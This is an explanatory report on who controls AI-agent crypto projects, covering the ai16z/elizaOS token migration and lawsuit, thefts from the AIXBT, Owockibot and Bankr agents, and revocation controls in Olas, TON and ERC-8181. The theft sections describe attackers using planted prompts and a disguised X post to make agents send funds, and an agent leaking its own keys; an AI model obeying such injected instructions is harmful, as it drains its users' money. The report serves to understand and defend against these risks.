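| Liquidity owned by the project | 2.5% | 0.275 billion | At the start |

The lawsuit describes this as a tenfold expansion, from 1.1 billion tokens to 11 billion. This exaggerates the effect, because each old token became six new ones. The documentation understates the growth from 6.6 billion to 11 billion, giving it as 40 percent when it is 67 percent. The 40 percent is the share of the final supply that did not come from converting old tokens.

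Someone with 11 million ai16z owned 1 percent of the old supply. After migrating, they had 66 million elizaOS, or 0.6 percent of the new supply, a stake 40 percent smaller. Only about 7.5 billion tokens were in circulation on 11 November, so they held 0.88 percent of the circulating supply at that point, and the rest of the dilution would come as the locked tokens were released.

The team did not need the old token's mint authority for any of this. It had told holders that only holders could approve new ai16z tokens. The migration did not change that rule but made it worthless, because the team could set any supply it liked for a token of its own. The chat summary for 20 December 2024 had already listed "Do not increase $ai16z token supply" among some partners' ideas, but this was a suggestion, not a promise to buyers.

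The team appears to have made the change without a binding vote. Own Your Mind's *ElizaOS*, an unsigned review, states that the team decided on the expansion without a formal on-chain vote. The review doesn't document this, but it fits the July discussion, in which nobody could point to a voting system. The review also notes that the team had promised to publish audits of the migration contracts but had not yet done so.

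### How the team decided who could migrate

Holders could keep their ai16z because no contract forced them to convert it, but the team and most exchanges were about to abandon the token. To convert, holders connected a wallet to the portal and chose an amount, and the migrator retired those tokens and issued new ones.

Five days after opening the portal, the team restricted it to a whitelist based on a snapshot of who held ai16z at 11:40 UTC on 11 November. ElizaOS (2025) explained that traders had been exploiting a gap between the prices of the two tokens. If ai16z cost 5 cents and elizaOS cost 1 cent, for example, a trader could buy one ai16z, convert it and sell the six new tokens for 6 cents. Such sales pushed down the price of elizaOS.

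The whitelist stopped that trade, but it presumably also excluded people who bought ai16z after the snapshot for other reasons. People whose tokens were in a liquidity pool at the time of the snapshot had to request manual help through a support ticket. The team could therefore decide individual cases, even though no one has described a blacklist in the old token's code. Who held the migrator's administrator key is unconfirmed.

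Holders who kept their tokens on an exchange had even less say. ElizaOS worked with Binance, Kraken, Bithumb and others to migrate their customers' tokens. Mobee, a smaller exchange, told its users it would stop trading ai16z on 20 November and convert their balances automatically the same day. An exchange can do this because it holds the keys to its customers' tokens, which leaves them with only a claim against the exchange.

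### What the class action alleged

Gorka Pikabea, an investor living in Spain, filed a proposed class action in the federal court for the Southern District of New York on 20 April 2026. Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud* gives the case number as 1:26-cv-3238 but dates the filing to 21 April. Burwick Law brought the case against Walters, Eliza Labs, Sebastian Quinn-Watson, the DAO and 50 unnamed parties.

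The proposed class covered people who had bought ai16z, including those who later migrated to elizaOS, between the launch and 20 April 2026. According to ClaimDepot, the complaint identified at least 3,945 wallet addresses with losses. It made six claims:

- deceptive business practices and false advertising under New York law;
- unfair competition and false advertising under California law;
- negligent misrepresentation;
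- unjust enrichment.

None of these is a claim of deliberate fraud, though headlines suggested otherwise. Pikabea could in principle have won without proving that anyone lied on purpose.

The suit alleged that the supposedly autonomous investment system was operated manually. ClaimDepot traces part of this allegation to a report by the crypto news site Protos on 30 October 2024 that humans operated the agent. The report came six days after the launch, when the project's notes still described real trading as a future step. Protos could have been right about human operation without revealing anything the team had hidden from readers of its FAQ.

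Much would have depended on which statements an ordinary buyer saw and how they read them. Walters's lawyers could have pointed to the FAQ, the simulation phase and the announcement's references to incremental progress. Pikabea's lawyers could have responded with the slogan that CoinDesk reported and the promise of a high degree of autonomy in the "early stages", a promise that is hard to reconcile with an agent that could not yet trade.

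The long class period helped the plaintiff because people were still buying in 2025 and 2026, by which time "the near future" should have arrived. It is unclear whether AI Marc ever traded real money without a person's approval. Own Your Mind credits it with the final decision on the fund's investments, but also finds that the team controlled all major decisions. The review gives no example of a trade. Walters told The Block in September 2025 that agents were "managing real capital today", but he was referring to agents built with his company's software in general, so his statement is little evidence about this fund.

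Blockport also reports an allegation that the core technology did not exist as the project had described it. The Eliza software did exist, and Own Your Mind counts 583 contributors to it and considers it well made. But Eliza is open source, so anyone can use it, and its popularity doesn't prove that ai16z's own agent used it to run a fund.

The complaint also alleged that insiders had sold large amounts near the peak and that the migration had moved value from ordinary holders to investors and team members. It covered an episode in November 2024, when a new token named after Eliza appeared and an older one with the same name lost about 87 percent of its value. Walters told CoinDesk that an unnamed partner had created the new token and that it was not an ai16z project. The complaint alleged that Walters had worked on it for at least two weeks, and that a wallet linked to an ai16z partner called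 Logan had sold just before his announcement.

### The settlement and the "dead" token

The case ended within four months. In early August 2026 Walters announced that the team had settled with a group of holders by handing over its remaining treasury and available funds. "Their claim was ridiculous," he wrote, but the team did not have the money to fight it. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) gives no figure for the payment. COIN360 reported that Walters also said he had never sold his ai16z holdings and had taken a modest salary. Those statements respond to the suggestion that he enriched himself, but not to the allegation that people operated the agent.

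The settlement does not establish which side was right. The defendants admitted nothing in the statements that The Block quotes, and a team without money may settle even a weak claim. The recipients are described as a group of holders, which suggests a private agreement with particular claimants. A settlement that bound the whole proposed class would have needed a judge's approval.

The payment is evidence that people controlled the treasury in 2026. They spent it to end a lawsuit against themselves, and nobody has suggested that an AI had to agree. This may not have been the same money that the fund held in 2024, since the migration had created a foundation with its own allocation. The original fund was due to expire on 24 October 2025, two weeks before the migration opened. When a fund on daos.fun expired, holders could normally burn their tokens for a share of the assets, but it is unclear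 whether ai16z holders ever had that opportunity.

Walters declared elizaOS completely dead. He said the foundation would wind down and there would be no more buybacks, support or changes to the supply. He did not need an admin key to do this, and the announcement did not pause any contract. Holders could still transfer the token on four blockchains and sell it to any willing buyer. The vesting contracts presumably continue to release tokens to the team and investors on schedule.

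The software also survived. Walters said he owned the intellectual property and would continue to develop Eliza without a token. Because the code is open source, people who run their own Eliza agents don't need his permission or the foundation's money. The token's end therefore stopped little besides trading, which had depended on the expectation that the team would keep working for token holders.

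### Evidence that a lawsuit can obtain

If the fund's wallet bought a token, the blockchain would record the amount, the price and the address that signed. The record would be the same whether the model chose the token and its software signed, the model suggested it and Walters approved, or Walters picked it himself. Contract code can show that a person was able to intervene, but not whether anyone did.

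Most of the evidence that separates these cases is on private computers. The server's logs would show whether the model produced an instruction before the transaction. The model's prompts would show whether someone had told it what to buy, and the team's messages might show people agreeing on trades. In an American lawsuit, a plaintiff can demand such records and question witnesses under oath during a stage called discovery. The ai16z case produced no public evidence of this kind before it ended.

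Courts can also connect addresses with people. A block explorer shows when the wallet attributed to Logan sold, but not who controlled it or what that person knew. An exchange that has checked its customers' identities may know who controlled the wallet, and a court can order it to disclose the name. Plaintiffs often sue unnamed parties, as Pikabea did, so they can add the names when they learn them.

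Such evidence would be central to a suit over Zerebro, another AI project with a token. The Canadian investor Jonathan Beckwith filed the suit in a federal court in New York, also in April 2026. He alleges that the founders, Jeffry Yu and Agustin Cortes, promoted fake AI, secretly controlled the token supply and ran an undisclosed market-making operation, according to ABA Journal's *Crypto founder who allegedly staged his death*. His suit includes a fraud claim, unlike Pikabea's. The founders' control of the supply remains unproven.

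A team doesn't need a mint authority to control a token's supply in this way. It can give up every power in the contract and still own most of the tokens through dozens of wallets that look unrelated. If those wallets trade with one another, outsiders may mistake the activity for demand. The procedure for checking a live contract would not detect any of this. Bank records, exchange accounts or a former colleague's testimony might reveal who controlled the wallets.

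Government investigators have brought similar accusations against companies outside the agent-token business. The law firm Weil's *Recent SEC and DOJ Enforcement Actions and Charges* describes a business whose service was supposed to work without human intervention, although contractors allegedly processed nearly all of its users' orders by hand. It also covers Ramil Palafox, who allegedly raised $198 million partly by making claims about an AI trading platform that he knew did not exist. In both cases the evidence concerns what people did behind the product, which inspecting its published code would not have revealed.

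Lawsuits are a poor substitute for checking permissions in advance, however, because they start after buyers have lost money. Even if a lawsuit proved that an AI had chosen every past trade, its team might still be able to overrule the next one. Pikabea asked for a constructive trust, which would have treated the defendants' tokens as held for the buyers' benefit. A court can order people to give up assets, but it cannot restore a market value of $2.5 billion. By Walters's account, the holders who settled received all that the team had left.

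## Three agents whose operators cut them off

The ai16z lawsuit ended before anyone had to produce the server logs that could have shown who ran its agent. With three other agents, thefts forced the operators to step in publicly, which showed that they could. AIXBT's maintainers closed a dashboard through which a thief had sent the agent commands. Owockibot's creator took it offline, and Bankr, a company that provides wallets for agents, stopped transactions across its platform. All three operators acted through servers and credentials, and none is known to have paused or upgraded a contract.

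### The dashboard that could spend AIXBT's money

AIXBT is a bot that comments on crypto markets on X. It launched on Virtuals in late 2024. Traders who hold its token get access to a website with its market analysis. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, calls it an autonomous bot, but The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH after hacker gained* (2025) calls it "supposedly autonomous".

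At 2:00 UTC on 18 March 2025, an intruder broke into the dashboard that AIXBT's maintainers used to operate the agent. According to the report in the AI Incident Database, the intruder queued two prompts that told the agent to send money from its wallet. The agent sent 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200. The wallet held real ETH, although the maintainers called it the agent's simulation wallet because they used it to build model portfolios.

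AIXBT's software could already spend from the wallet and acted on prompts sent through the dashboard, so the intruder apparently did not need the wallet's private key to steal from it. Anyone logged in to the dashboard could order a payment, presumably including the maintainers. It is unclear whether the dashboard limited the size of a payment or required a second person to confirm it.

The Block's account of the attack is less consistent. It quotes the maintainer, known as 0rxbt, as saying that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation" and came from access to the dashboard. But it also suggests that the attacker used a series of social media posts to coax the bot into paying, and it does not rule out a scam. The two explanations may have become mixed up because the fraudulent prompts were "malicious replies". The dashboard may have let an operator add messages to the queue of posts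 waiting for the bot to answer.

The difference matters for deciding which control worked. Closing the dashboard removed the way in if the intruder needed it, but would not have prevented another theft if any stranger could talk the bot into paying by posting on X. 0rxbt had a reason to prefer the dashboard explanation, since it meant the fault lay in a password or a server rather than in the AI that the project was selling. Still, the maintainers left the bot's X account running, which would have been reckless if they believed that posts alone could empty its wallets.

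### What AIXBT's maintainers shut down

The maintainers suspended access to the dashboard, moved to other servers and replaced keys. Changing servers protects against anything an intruder may have left on the old ones, and replacing keys makes copies of the old keys useless. The reports don't specify which keys they replaced. The private key of an ordinary blockchain account can't be changed, so if the wallet's key was among them, the maintainers would have had to open a new account and move any remaining money there.

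They could do all this without Virtuals' contracts. They could change servers, which suggests that at least part of AIXBT ran on machines they controlled, not only on Virtuals' hosted runtime.

The response took at most about 16 hours, because 0rxbt had announced all three measures by the time The Block published its report at 18:11 UTC on the day of the theft. Nobody has published when the maintainers noticed the loss, so the time from discovery to shutdown may have been much shorter. A post from the bot's own account still described the server migration as upcoming, so the maintainers may have closed the dashboard first and finished the move later.

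AIXBT itself was never halted, as far as the reports show. The maintainers insisted that the AI and its X account were fine and that the theft had not affected its core systems. They had closed one of the channels people used to control the agent, but it kept posting. Its token kept trading on Base and Solana, where it fell by more than 21 percent that day to about $0.094.

Neither report mentions a contract pause or upgrade, and it is hard to see how either could have helped. The thief took ETH, the network's own currency. No token contract records who owns ETH, so no team can pause it or blacklist a holder. Pausing the AIXBT token, if its contract allowed that, would have stopped holders from transferring their tokens while leaving the thief free to spend the ETH. Somebody had reported the thief's addresses, and exchanges can sometimes freeze stolen money, but only if the thief deposits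 it at an exchange that cooperates.

### Owockibot's leaked keys

Owockibot was an agent with its own wallet. In February 2026 it leaked the wallet's keys, which led to a loss of about $2,100. Its creator then removed its internet access in response.

That is a much more complete shutdown than AIXBT's. An agent without a connection can't read messages, post or send a blockchain transaction, whatever its model produces. If the model runs on another company's servers, as most large models do, the agent can't generate any output either. The creator only needed control of the computer or the network settings.

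Disconnecting the agent stopped it from leaking anything else, but the leaked keys still worked. To protect any remaining money, the creator would have had to move it to a new address. How long the agent stayed online after the creator learned of the leak is unconfirmed.

No pause function could have recalled the keys, but a wallet contract could have let a human owner cancel the leaked key's permission to spend.

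Base's developer documentation warns of one way such leaks happen. If a developer asks an agent to create its own wallet by generating a random private key, the key appears in the agent's conversation. Other software may log or store that conversation, and anything that can read the agent's prompt history can extract the key. Base therefore recommends dedicated wallet services, which keep the key away from the runtime. The agent sends transaction requests to the service and never receives the key.

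An agent that never sees its key can't leak it, but it depends on a company that can refuse to sign for it. Users of one service on Base's list felt the effects of this dependence in May 2026.

### How Bankr holds an agent's wallet

Bankr lets people trade by typing instructions in ordinary language on its website, in Telegram or by tagging its bot on X. It also provides wallets for other people's agents, and its introduction advertises it as "the financial rails for self-sustaining AI agents". An agent gets a wallet and launches a token, a share of the trading fees goes to the wallet, and the agent uses the fees to pay for its language model. In its summary of the scheme, Bankr promises "No ongoing funding required."

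The sums can be small. HivemindOS's *Bankr Documentation*, a third-party copy of the company's developer guide, lists a fee of 1.2 percent on each trade, of which the token's creator receives 57 percent. An agent would earn about 68 cents for every $100 traded. A Bankr subscription costs $20 a month, so the agent's token would need roughly $2,900 of trades a month for the fees to cover it. An agent that uses more expensive models pays for them separately.

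"Self-sustaining" is therefore a claim about income. It doesn't mean that an agent can operate without Bankr, which handles the wallet, the token launch and often access to the model. Bankr's LLM Gateway passes an agent's requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other model providers, and Bankr could cut off that access too. If Bankr cut it off, an agent that used Bankr only as a wallet and got its model elsewhere would lose only its access to money.

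Another company holds the keys. Privy's *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025), an article by Bankr's wallet provider, explains that Privy creates a wallet on its servers when someone first contacts the bot and ties it to that person's X account. The user never handles a private key, and Bankr's bot can make transactions on the user's behalf. In March 2025 the bot created a wallet for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after someone asked Grok about tokens on Base. The bot then launched a token, DRB, which attracted 96,000 traders in less than two weeks.

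An attacker used a disguised instruction on X to make Grok and Bankr's bot send 3 billion DRB out of that wallet, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), a 4 May entry in its list of AI incidents. The tokens were worth between $150,000 and $200,000. The attacker didn't need to get a key from either bot because Bankr's bot already had permission to spend.

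### The lockdown of 19 May

About two weeks later, Bankr's users began reporting that someone had got into their wallets. The company acknowledged the reports and halted transactions as a precaution before it established that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*.

"We've temporarily locked things down while we work through the details," Bankr wrote in a short post on X dated 19 May, promising to reimburse all losses. The post appears in MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System After Hacker Breaches 14 Crypto*. According to MetaTrader, the lockdown covered swaps, transfers and the creation of new tokens. Bankr also warned users not to sign any transactions for the time being and told the owners of the 14 wallets to abandon them and set up new ones.

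An analyst named Xian thought the attack had involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. Bankr did not explain in its post how the attacker got in.

Bankr evidently acted before it understood the problem, which is the right order when money is being stolen. It stopped everyone from trading to protect an unknown number of wallets, which turned out to be 14. The available reports don't give the time of the first theft, the first complaint or the halt, so nobody can calculate from them how long the attacker had.

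### Where the block acted

Bankr's post doesn't identify the mechanism, but there are only three places where such a block could have worked.

| Place | How it would stop a transaction | How likely it is |
|---|---|---|
| A contract on the blockchain | By rejecting the transaction after somebody has signed it | Very unlikely, because the wallets share no contract that could do this |
| Privy, the wallet provider | By refusing to sign | Possible, since Privy lets its customers restrict or cancel signing |
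| Bankr's servers | By refusing to prepare the transaction or pass it on for signing | Most likely, because Bankr already had such controls |

A contract is the least plausible explanation because private keys control these wallets, as Base's documentation shows. A person can send ETH from an ordinary account without calling any contract, so Bankr has nothing on the ledger to pause. The lockdown also covered the whole platform. In May 2026 Base's guide to the Bankr wallet listed five networks, including Solana, which doesn't run Ethereum-style contracts. Bankr would have needed a separate on-chain control on each network.

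By contrast, Bankr's servers could already refuse requests. A pre-incident copy of Bankr's instructions for agents describes read-only API keys, which let an agent look up balances, prices and research but not make swaps or transfers, launch tokens or claim fees. If an agent with such a key asks Bankr to sign or submit a transaction, the server returns error 403, the standard web code for a refused request. Bankr could have applied a similar rule to every customer at once. The three activities it stopped are all on its menu of services, which suggests that it switched off features of its product.

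The server checks more than an agent's permissions. Bankr's guide to its wallet API warns that a swap may fail with the same error because a security scan has flagged the token being bought. According to the developer guide that HivemindOS copied, Bankr screens every transaction before it is signed. All of these controls act before the transaction reaches the blockchain, so a refusal leaves no trace there.

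Bankr may have applied the block through Privy. Privy's *USER WALLETS* explains that a developer's servers can use authorisation keys to request signatures automatically, within policies that the developer sets. Bankr could have tightened those policies or withdrawn its own authorisation. According to Privy's security notes, cancelling a compromised session also blocks any further signing requests. If the attacker had stolen credentials that worked with Privy directly, a block at Privy would have been stronger than one on Bankr's servers, because the attacker's requests would have bypassed those servers.

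In either case Bankr made the decision and could carry it out without a vote, a timelock or several people's signatures on the ledger. The company may require more than one employee to approve a lockdown, but outsiders cannot check this.

### Whether the wallets belonged to their users

Base's documentation stated in March 2026 that Bankr managed the private keys. By May, another page described the same product as a "self-custodied" wallet, meaning that the owner alone controls the money. Privy also uses both descriptions, with wallets "managed on behalf of the user" in its article about Bankr and a promise of self-custodial security on its product page.

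The lockdown is a practical test of these descriptions. A self-custodied wallet should let its owner move money even when the software's supplier refuses to help. Privy's security notes mention a page where people can export the keys of embedded wallets. If Bankr's customers could do that in May, they could have loaded the key into another wallet and carried on during the lockdown. Otherwise, Bankr had frozen their money, even if no employee could have spent it.

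It's unconfirmed which of these applied. An attacker who had exported a key could also have kept using it after the lockdown. Privy's design makes other forms of key theft difficult, because the complete key exists only during signing, inside a trusted execution environment. Bankr's advice to abandon the 14 wallets suggests that it did not want to rely on the lockdown to keep the attacker out.

Some customers connect a wallet they already own, such as MetaMask, which stores the key on the user's device. Bankr doesn't hold the keys to these wallets, according to the guide that HivemindOS copied. The lockdown would have stopped these customers from trading through Bankr, but they could have used their wallets to trade elsewhere.

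### What went on without Bankr

The lockdown did not recover what the attacker had already taken, so Bankr could only promise to compensate the victims with other money.

The tokens that agents had launched through Bankr should have kept trading, since people with other wallets could still buy and sell in the tokens' pools. According to Privy, Bankr used Clanker's contracts to launch tokens in 2025, and the later developer guide lists a share of fees for another launch system, Doppler. Trades would have kept generating fees for the agents, but the agents presumably couldn't claim or spend those fees through Bankr until it lifted the block.

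An agent that ran on its developer's own computer could also have kept running and posting. If the lockdown also blocked automatic top-ups, an agent that paid for its model through Bankr could have run only until it used up the credit it had already bought.

A halt of this kind can also hurt people the attacker never reached. Bankr offers stop orders, which sell a token when its price falls to a chosen level. According to the guide, Bankr's agent watches the price and makes the trade. During the lockdown the agent could presumably watch but not sell, so a customer who relied on a stop order would have been unprotected if the market fell.

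Bankr's current help page, *Protecting Your Account*, describes a narrower version of the same control for each customer. A switch labelled "Pause all transactions" blocks all outgoing transactions from one wallet, and customers can revoke a single API key without affecting the others. By default, a wallet can't send more than $500 in one transaction or in any 24 hours. The transfer from Grok's wallet was 300 to 400 times that limit. It is unclear whether these controls existed in May or Bankr added them because of the thefts.

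Customers change the settings on Bankr's website, so an attacker who logs in as the customer might be able to raise the limits first. According to the help page, customers can guard against this by restricting transfers to a list of permitted recipients. The list has a cooldown period, which presumably delays transfers to newly added addresses. This resembles a timelock, but Bankr's servers enforce the delay, so a customer can't read the setting on a block explorer, and Bankr could change how it works without leaving a record on the blockchain.

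## Agent wallets with a human owner: Olas, TON and two Ethereum proposals

Bankr could stop its customers' agents from spending because their transactions passed through its servers. Other projects use contracts that outsiders can read to set what an agent and a person can each control. Olas, a protocol for running agents on several blockchains, lets the agent's programs control the money while they run and may let the owner recover it afterwards. On TON, a blockchain closely linked to the messaging app Telegram, an owner can cut off an agent's access to its wallet at any time. An Ethereum proposal called ERC-8181 tries to do without an owner. Another, ERC-8004, has registries that record who owns an agent and which wallet it uses, but it holds no money.

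### An Olas service from registration to deployment

Much of the Olas code still uses the project's older name, Autonolas, and calls an agent a service. A service consists of one or more copies of a program, called instances. Operators run the instances on their own computers, and each instance has its own blockchain address. A separate party, the owner, sets up the service and can end it.

Olas' *Manage the life cycle of a service* describes five states:

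| State | What happens | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-Registration | The owner can change some of the service's parameters | The owner activates registration |
| Active Registration | Operators register their instances' addresses | The last slot fills, or the owner terminates the service |
| Finished Registration | Every slot is full, but this deployment has no wallet yet | The owner deploys a Safe multisig or terminates |
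| Deployed | Operators can switch on their instances | The owner terminates |
| Terminated Bonded | The operators' deposits, called bonds, are still locked | Unbonding returns the service to Pre-Registration |

An operator cannot register an instance under the operator's own address, and an instance's address can belong to only one service at a time. These rules require separate keys, but the documented conditions do not prevent one person from owning a service and running all its instances through different addresses.

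The instances control the Safe together. A sample in Olas' *autonomy service*, the manual for a command-line tool, shows a service with four instances and a threshold of three, so one hacked or faulty instance can't spend the money alone. But an operator who runs three of the instances has enough keys to empty the wallet.

The owner normally isn't a signer while the service is deployed, so the owner can't approve or block a payment. The owner's main power over a running service is to terminate it.

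### Whether an Olas owner can recover the money

Termination changes the service's state in the registry but doesn't switch off the operators' computers. The manual treats the return of the wallet as a separate step, in which the instances are supposed to transfer the Safe to the owner after termination. An instance that has crashed or been compromised may not do so.

The owner can then use the `recover-multisig` command, but only if they deployed the Safe with a recovery module and the service has returned to Pre-Registration. Like other Safe modules, the recovery module doesn't need the signers' approval, so it works even if the instances don't sign. According to Olas, recovery also runs automatically when the owner reactivates the service.

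It is less clear who can delay the process. The life-cycle guide describes unbonding as something the owner does, while the command manual requires that "all operators have unbonded". If each operator has to unbond personally, an operator who disappears could leave the service stuck in the Terminated Bonded state and the owner without the wallet.

If three of the four instances start sending money to a stranger, the owner can terminate the service immediately, but those instances may still have enough signatures to spend until the recovery module removes them. Persuading operators to switch off two of the machines could work faster, because the remaining two can't reach the threshold. This won't work if a thief has copied the keys and can sign from elsewhere.

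If the owner deployed the Safe without the recovery module, recovery depends on the instances' keys. Losing two of the four keys would leave too few signatures to move the money, and it would be stuck permanently. The list of modules enabled on the service's Safe shows whether the owner has the recovery module.

Olas opened the module to outside researchers in a contest from 22 January to 9 February 2026. Code4rena's *Olas audit details* (2026) lists 40 contract files in scope, including the recovery module and the proxy of the contract that manages services, and $62,000 in total awards. The rules excluded problems that users cause themselves, such as losing the keys that control a service. The rules also described the Olas DAO as "always considered trusted", so a contestant could expect no reward for showing what the DAO might do with its powers.

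### What the Olas DAO can upgrade

People who lock OLAS, the protocol's token, receive voting tokens called veOLAS. A governor contract counts their votes and sends successful proposals to a timelock, which carries them out. Autonolas describes this as the standard OpenZeppelin arrangement, extended to other networks by contracts that pass the timelock's instructions over bridges.

In June 2026, Autonolas DAO voted on *Olas Governance and Community Multisig (CM) Guard activation* (2026), which transferred the timelock's admin, proposer, executor and canceller roles to a new governor contract. The proposal also replaced the code behind two proxies. One runs the token's economic rules. The other, ServiceManager, handles services through their life cycle, and the proposal upgraded it on Ethereum, Gnosis, Polygon, Arbitrum, Optimism, Base and Celo.

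The DAO could use the same power to change how owners register or terminate services. New code might reject every request to start a service. Existing Safes are separate contracts, so replacing ServiceManager wouldn't by itself give the DAO the money in them or stop their signers. But it could still affect an owner's chance of recovery, because recovery requires the service to return to Pre-Registration.

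Two addresses cast all 978,210 votes in favour, and nobody voted against. Those votes were enough to change contracts on seven networks. Tally, the website that displayed the vote, listed the quorum as 7.22 million, but that was probably not the minimum that applied, because a standard OpenZeppelin governor doesn't carry out a proposal that misses its quorum.

The timelock gave users almost no extra warning. The proposal was queued at 10:27 on 15 June and was in force at 10:33, so the delay was at most six minutes. Users who followed the vote had more notice, because the proposal had been published four and a half days earlier.

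### What the community multisig can pause

Olas also has a community multisig, whose signers can make some changes without a vote. A contract called GuardCM restricts what they can do. It is what Safe calls a guard, a contract that can reject a transaction even after enough signers have approved it. According to Autonolas, the guard is meant to keep the signers' actions in line with the DAO's wishes and ensure that the DAO can reverse those actions.

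The June proposal set a new list of permitted functions. The signers can:

- call `pause()` on the Treasury, which holds protocol funds;
- close offers in the Depository, another of the protocol's financial contracts;
- collect funds with `drainServiceSlashedFunds()` and related functions in the service registries.

Judging by its name, the drain function collects penalties taken from operators' bonds, not money from the services' Safes. The list contains no function for unpausing the Treasury, so presumably the signers can pause it but need a vote to unpause it. None of the listed functions terminates a service, removes an instance from a Safe or switches off a program.

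The DAO can overrule these signers because its timelock is a module on their Safe. The June proposal used that module to install the new guard without their signatures. The DAO can also change the list, so its voters can remove the limits on the signers. The signers' names and the number of signatures they need are unconfirmed, though anyone can read their addresses and the signature threshold from the Safe.

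### Owner and operator keys on TON

TON's agentic wallets let the owner act much sooner. TON Tech, part of a company called The Open Platform, developed them as an open-source standard. The Defiant's *Developers of Telegram's Crypto Wallet Launch Agentic Wallets* reports that users fund a separate wallet for each agent, set a budget and can revoke access at any time.

Each wallet is a contract that stores three things: the address of the owner's ordinary wallet, the agent's public key (called the operator key) and a number that stops anyone from reusing an old signed transaction. TON Docs' *Agentic wallet contracts* explains how an owner sets one up:

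1. The agent generates a pair of keys and saves the private one in a local configuration file.
2. The owner deploys the contract from an ordinary TON wallet and supplies the agent's public key.
3. The contract checks that the deployment came from the owner's address. If it didn't, the wallet stays uninitialised.
4. The agent receives the new wallet's address and can sign transactions with its private key.

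The agent never receives the owner's key, so a thief who copies the operator key from the agent's computer can't reach the owner's main wallet. But anyone who gets the owner's key can empty that wallet and every agentic wallet that depends on it.

The owner can rotate the operator key, replacing it with a new one while keeping the same contract and balance. This is useful if somebody may have copied the key but the agent is behaving properly. The owner can also revoke access by setting the key to zero. Nobody can then sign as the agent, and the owner can withdraw whatever remains.

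The guide also lists key rotation among the tasks a user can give the agent. It is unclear whether the agent only prepares the change for the owner to approve. Even if the agent can replace its own key, the owner should still be able to revoke the new one, because the owner's address holds that power.

An operator key can spend everything in the wallet until the owner revokes it. TON Docs describes no daily limit, list of permitted recipients or approval for large payments, so the "budget" is apparently just the amount the owner deposits. Bankr's wallets have a default daily limit, but it depends on Bankr's servers, while TON's contract enforces the owner's right to withdraw without an intermediary.

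Revoking an agent's access to one wallet doesn't stop its program or affect any other wallet it has a key to. An owner who has given an agent several wallets would need to revoke its access to each.

### Whether the TON contracts are still unaudited

The developers warn, "Agentic wallet contracts have not been audited", and advise people to use a test network for experiments. The warning was on the TON Docs page in May 2026 and was still there in late June, after the developers had updated the page to call TON's currency Gram instead of Toncoin. No later audit is known. The contracts' source code is public, but this doesn't show that a qualified reviewer has examined it.

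The project's setup instructions are less cautious. In late July, TON Docs' *Quick start with agentic wallets* asked users for a funded wallet on the main network, so anyone who followed the steps would deposit real money in contracts that the developers recommended testing with worthless tokens.

The missing audit matters most for revocation. If the code that checks the operator key has a flaw, an agent or thief might still be able to spend after the owner sets the key to zero. The rest of this description assumes the contract works as documented.

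### Revoking an agent with $1,000

Suppose an owner puts $1,000 into an agentic wallet, and at noon the agent starts sending $40 to a stranger every 15 seconds. The owner notices after about three minutes, opens the dashboard and selects "Revoke". These times are invented, and the calculation ignores fees.

| Time | Event | Lost so far | Left in the wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The agent makes its first payment | $40 | $960 |
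| 12:03:05 | The owner notices | $520 | $480 |
| 12:04:05 | The owner signs the revocation | $680 | $320 |
| 12:04:20 | The network confirms the revocation | $720 | $280 |
| 12:04:30 | The agent tries to pay again and fails | $720 | $280 |

The agent made one more payment after the owner had signed, because the old key worked until the contract processed the revocation. The loss is therefore:

`loss = the smaller of $1,000 and ($40 × payments made before confirmation)`

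At this rate the agent would empty the wallet with its 25th payment, at 12:06:00. An owner who took seven minutes would recover nothing. If the agent sent the whole $1,000 in one transaction, even an owner watching the dashboard would probably be too late.

Revoking an agent's access can't reverse a payment, so limiting the deposit caps the loss more reliably than revoking quickly. An owner who deposited $100 at a time would risk $100 before each refill. That protection would disappear if a program refilled the wallet automatically without checking what the agent had done.

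The agent might also trade the money instead of sending it away. If it swapped $300 for tokens that proved a poor investment, the wallet would still hold them. The owner could revoke the key and withdraw the tokens, losing only their drop in value and the cost of the trade.

### ERC-8181 and its executors

ERC-8181 is a proposed Ethereum standard for agents that have no owner in the usual sense. Antoine says it was submitted on 4 December 2025, in an article for Ethernal, which sells a blockchain explorer. Kieran Cyan and Michael Alan Ruderman of a group called Cyan Society wrote the proposal. Cyan is apparently an AI agent, since the article describes an agent named Kieran carrying out the proposal's first test.

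A token-bound account is a wallet controlled by whoever owns a particular NFT. In *ERC-8181*, Cyan and Ruderman propose moving that NFT into the account itself. The account then owns the NFT that controls it, so no person holds the NFT.

Something still has to sign transactions for the account. The contract gives this power to addresses called executors, and it stores each executor's permissions as a bitmap, a single number whose binary digits each switch one permission on or off. Antoine (2026), in *The Agent That Owns Itself*, lists six:

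| Value | Permission | What it appears to allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `EXECUTE_CALL` | Calling other contracts from the agent's account |
| 2 | `EXECUTE_DELEGATECALL` | Running another contract's code on the account's own data |
| 4 | `ANCHOR` | Recording a hash of the agent's memory or work |
| 8 | `MANAGE_EXECUTORS` | Adding, removing or changing executors |
| 16 | `TRANSFER_ASSETS` | Moving the agent's assets |
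| 32 | `SUBMIT_LIVENESS` | Reporting that the agent is still active |

An executor's number is the sum of its permissions' values. A trading program that may call contracts and move assets has 1 + 16 = 17, while a monitoring program that may only report activity has 32.

Some permissions are broader than their names suggest. An executor with `MANAGE_EXECUTORS` could presumably give itself or an ally all six permissions, for a total of 63. Transferring most Ethereum tokens involves calling the token's contract, so an executor with `EXECUTE_CALL` might be able to move tokens without `TRANSFER_ASSETS` unless the code blocks such calls.

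The agent in the published test had much less power than the phrase "owns itself" implies. On 28 December 2025, it recorded a hash of its own memory on Base Sepolia, a test network. According to Cyan and Ruderman, it chose when to do this and there was "no human in the loop". But Antoine reports that the executor in that deployment had only the `ANCHOR` permission, so it couldn't spend money or appoint other executors. The test showed that a program could make a record without somebody approving it at the time, but not that an agent could manage its own property.

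### What the recovery nominee can do

The proposal also lets a nominee, which is an address, recover the agent if it stops working. The contract stores the nominee and a timeout in seconds. An executor regularly submits a "liveness proof", and if these proofs stop for longer than the timeout, the nominee can call `triggerRecovery()`.

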